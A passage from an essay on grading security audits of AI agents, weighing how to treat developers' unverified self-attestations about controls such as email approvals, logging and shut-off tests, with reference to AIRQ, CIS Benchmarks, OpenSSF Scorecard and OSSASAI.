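These discounts reflect how likely a finding is to affect the running agent, so applying them to developers' answers extends them beyond their original purpose. A designer might still want to give a yes a quarter of the credit for a verified pass. The document agent would then score 50% with four yeses, and 45% if the developer admitted the two gaps. The reward for lying would fall from 20 points to five. At a 10% chance of getting caught, the loss needed to deter lying would have to exceed 50 points instead of 200, which is easier to arrange but still large for one wrong answer.

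Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes a rating of AI agents that is based on public evidence and limits credit according to the quality of that evidence. AIRQ scores each of five kinds of defence from 0 to 3. A defence can score 3 only with publicly verifiable evidence, such as open-source code or published security tests. Detailed vendor documentation allows up to 2, an inference from the agent's architecture allows 1, and no evidence means 0. AIRQ scores each agent in its documented default configuration, so an optional sandbox doesn't raise the score even if most users switch it on.

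The sum of the five scores, $D$, then goes into a formula with the agent's exposure to attack, $A$, and the damage it could do if compromised, $B$:

$$\text{AIRQ} = B \times \frac{A \times D / 7 + 5}{A + 5}$$

A higher result is better because it means an organisation can safely adopt more capability. Take an invented agent with $A = 6$ and $B = 6$. If each defence scores 1, $D = 5$ and the result is 5.06. If the vendor publishes detailed documentation that earns each defence a 2, $D = 10$ and the result is 7.40. The agent also moves from "Exposed Giants" to "Fortified Leaders", a group that requires a $D$ of at least 7.

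The vendor writes that documentation, so much of it is a more elaborate attestation. The cap limits the credit it can receive, but a vendor can still reach the best group even if no one has tested its defences. Outsiders can at least disprove a published technical description more easily than a tick on a form.

Adversa AI acknowledges that its rule penalises closed-source agents with strong controls that outsiders cannot verify. It defends the rule as putting the burden of proof on the vendor.

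AIRQ also has a useful rule for approvals. If a user can bypass them in one step, for example by setting an option at launch, that kind of defence can't score above 1, however good the documentation is. The rule would have applied to the document agent when its firm ran the Friday job with approvals turned off.

### Tools that keep unverified answers out

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes recommended settings for operating systems and other software, along with a tool that checks them. CIS labels a recommendation "Automated" if software can decide whether a system passes, and "Manual" if a person has to investigate. Manual recommendations appear in the tool's report but don't count toward the overall score. CIS considers them equally important and warns that a user who looks only at the automated results may leave security gaps.

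CIS used to call the two kinds of recommendation "Scored" and "Not Scored". It dropped those names because many members wrongly thought that unscored recommendations mattered less (CIS, 2021). Their mistake was understandable, since leaving something out of a total suggests that it doesn't matter.

Users can also remove recommendations from the score themselves. The formula in CIS's *Benchmarks* divides passes by recommendations assessed, leaving out any the user has "excepted". If the document agent's firm excepted its two failed checks, its score would rise from 67% to 100%. CIS requires a written reason, an end date and a system administrator's approval for each exception, and it lists the exceptions with the results. These precautions are sensible for a firm checking its own machines, but the administrator probably works for that firm, and an audited party shouldn't be able to choose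 which checks to leave out of a grade that customers read.

OpenSSF, which runs the Best Practices badge, also has an automated tool called Scorecard that gives open-source projects up to 10 points on each of several checks. It shows a question mark when it can't reach a result. Maintainers can annotate a check. OpenSSF describes these annotations as context to display alongside the result and doesn't mention any effect on the score.

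An annotation must use one of five fixed reasons. One is "remediated", which OpenSSF illustrates with a dangerous workflow that runs only after maintainers have verified and approved it. This is very close to check 7, since it is a claim about what people do. Another reason, "not-detected", is for a safeguard that Scorecard missed, such as an update tool that maintainers configured in the repository's settings instead of in a file. Scorecard might give such a project 0 out of 10 for update tools, and a reader would see both the zero and the explanation.

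But self-reports can get into Scorecard's total indirectly. One of its checks verifies that a project has the self-awarded Best Practices badge, so the project's own answers contribute to an automated score. An agent scanner would make the same mistake if it recorded a pass for check 7 because a project's documentation contained the sentence "a person approves every external email".

OSSASAI, the security standard with the sample conformance statement, makes a control binding only if it has a clear method of verification, according to GenSecAI's *OSSASAI Control Catalog*. The method doesn't have to be automatic. The catalogue combines an automated check with a manual review for approval steps on high-risk actions, and some other controls rely on human assessment alone.

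This avoids giving points for claims that nobody could test. It also means that a question such as "Do the approvers read the emails?" might be missing from the standard, because it's hard to say how an auditor would verify the answer. A customer reading the results then wouldn't be reminded to ask it. Including the question in the audit without grading the answer would lose less information.

### The case for counting attestations

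Excluding the unreadable checks can rank firms in the wrong order. Suppose all four of the developer's answers about the document agent are true, so a complete audit would give the agent 80%. A rival's agent has perfect files but none of the four controls: nobody approves its emails, its log has gaps, production differs from the scanned files, and nobody has tested the shut-off. A complete audit would give it 60%. If the tool leaves out the four unreadable checks, the first agent scores 67% and the rival's scores 100%.

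A grade also affects where firms spend their time. The document agent's developer could pin every MCP server package to a specific version in a few minutes, which would raise the score from 67% to 83%. Training the approvers to read each email properly might take weeks and would add nothing to the score. If the grade brings in customers, firms will tend to do the work that a scanner can detect.

Crediting each yes may be more accurate on average than excluding it. Suppose 90% of yeses are true. An agent with four passes, two failures and four yeses would have a true score of 76% on average. Crediting the yeses gives 80%, 4 points too high, while excluding them gives 67%, 9 points too low.

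These are good arguments against a grade that ignores organisational controls. I don't think they justify credit for an unsupported yes, because the 90% figure probably wouldn't last once points depended on the answer. Even while it lasted, the errors would favour firms without the controls, the ones a customer most needs to identify.

### Panels, coverage figures and ceilings

A tool could leave the answers out of the grade and print them in a separate panel beside it, for example "Verified: 4 of 6 passed. Attested but not verified: 4 yes, 0 no." The panel keeps check 7 visible and lets a developer honestly answer no without losing points. It works only if people read it. Scorecard's command-line version shows annotations only to users who add an extra option, and presumably many never do. A panel should therefore appear right next to the grade and list the most severe checks first.

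A coverage figure shows the customer that the rival's 100% comes from only 60% of the checks. The figure should count only what the tool has verified. If it counted answers too, four quick ticks would raise it to 100%. It should also weight checks by importance. If check 7 had three times the weight of each other check, the total weight would be 12, the scanner would have verified 6, and coverage would fall from 60% to 50%. With any coverage figure, though, readers have to combine two numbers themselves, and the larger one is easier to remember.

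With a ceiling on the grade, they don't have to do the combining themselves. Suppose no agent can get more than a C until someone has verified that check 7 passes. The rival with perfect files then drops from an A to a C. The document agent still has a D, so the order is still wrong, but its firm can now correct it. If an auditor verifies all four controls, the agent scores 80% and gets a B, while the rival stays at C.

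The ceiling also gives firms with high scores a reason to accept tests. Under exclusion alone, testing one more control raises a firm's score on average only if the chance of passing is higher than the firm's current score. The document agent, at 67%, would rise to 71% if check 7 passed and fall to 57% if it failed. The rival, already at 100%, would stay there if it passed another test and drop if it failed. With a ceiling, a firm that has perfect files and good approvals still needs the test to get an A.

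Whether the ceiling works depends on what lifts it. If a bare yes is enough, the rival's developer can go from a C to an A by ticking one box. That false answer would add at least 21 points, because a C ends at 79% and the rival's score without the ceiling is 100%. When the tool credited each yes, a false answer added 10 points. The ceiling would therefore increase the reward for lying and show developers which question to lie about.

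If a blank leaves the grade ceiling at C but answering "no" lowers it to D, developers will leave the question blank. The ceiling therefore has to be the same for "yes", "no", "don't know" and a blank, and only corroboration at the evidence level the customer needs should raise it.

This ceiling may keep a small firm at a C it doesn't deserve if the firm has careful approvers but no independent mail log. The report can at least print the reason, such as "C: nobody has verified the email approvals". A customer who knows and trusts the firm can then decide to ignore the ceiling.

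### How an answer can matter without earning points

A developer's yes can prompt a test, and the test result then determines the score. In the answer about April, Patel named the approval log, so an auditor knows which file to get and whom to ask for it. If the log shows that staff approved every email, check 7 passes and the score rises to 71%. If it shows an unapproved email, the score falls to 57%, as it would have if Patel had said no and the auditor had tested the control anyway.

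If auditors tested only "no" answers, firms with gaps would answer "yes" to avoid a test. When auditors test "yes" answers, a firm without the control does better to admit the gap or not answer, and its grade then stays under the ceiling. An auditor who can't test every "yes" can start with the most severe checks and pick some of the others at random. An untested "yes" doesn't count toward the grade.

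An answer can also contradict the files, as when the developer says the log is complete but the scanner finds no structured logging in the email tool. The audit tool should show the answer and the finding together and ask the developer to explain. If another program logs the emails, the developer can point to its records. The tool shouldn't deduct extra points for the contradiction, since that would punish honest mistakes and teach people to answer as little as possible. If the log turns out to have gaps, check 8 fails on that evidence.

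Check 9 needs different treatment, because an answer of no means that the 67% describes a system that customers aren't using. The tool should request the production files, scan them and replace the grade, rather than deduct points. A dishonest developer whose production system is worse would answer yes and keep the 67%, so the tool should compare the hashes for every firm that gives it access, whatever the developer answers.
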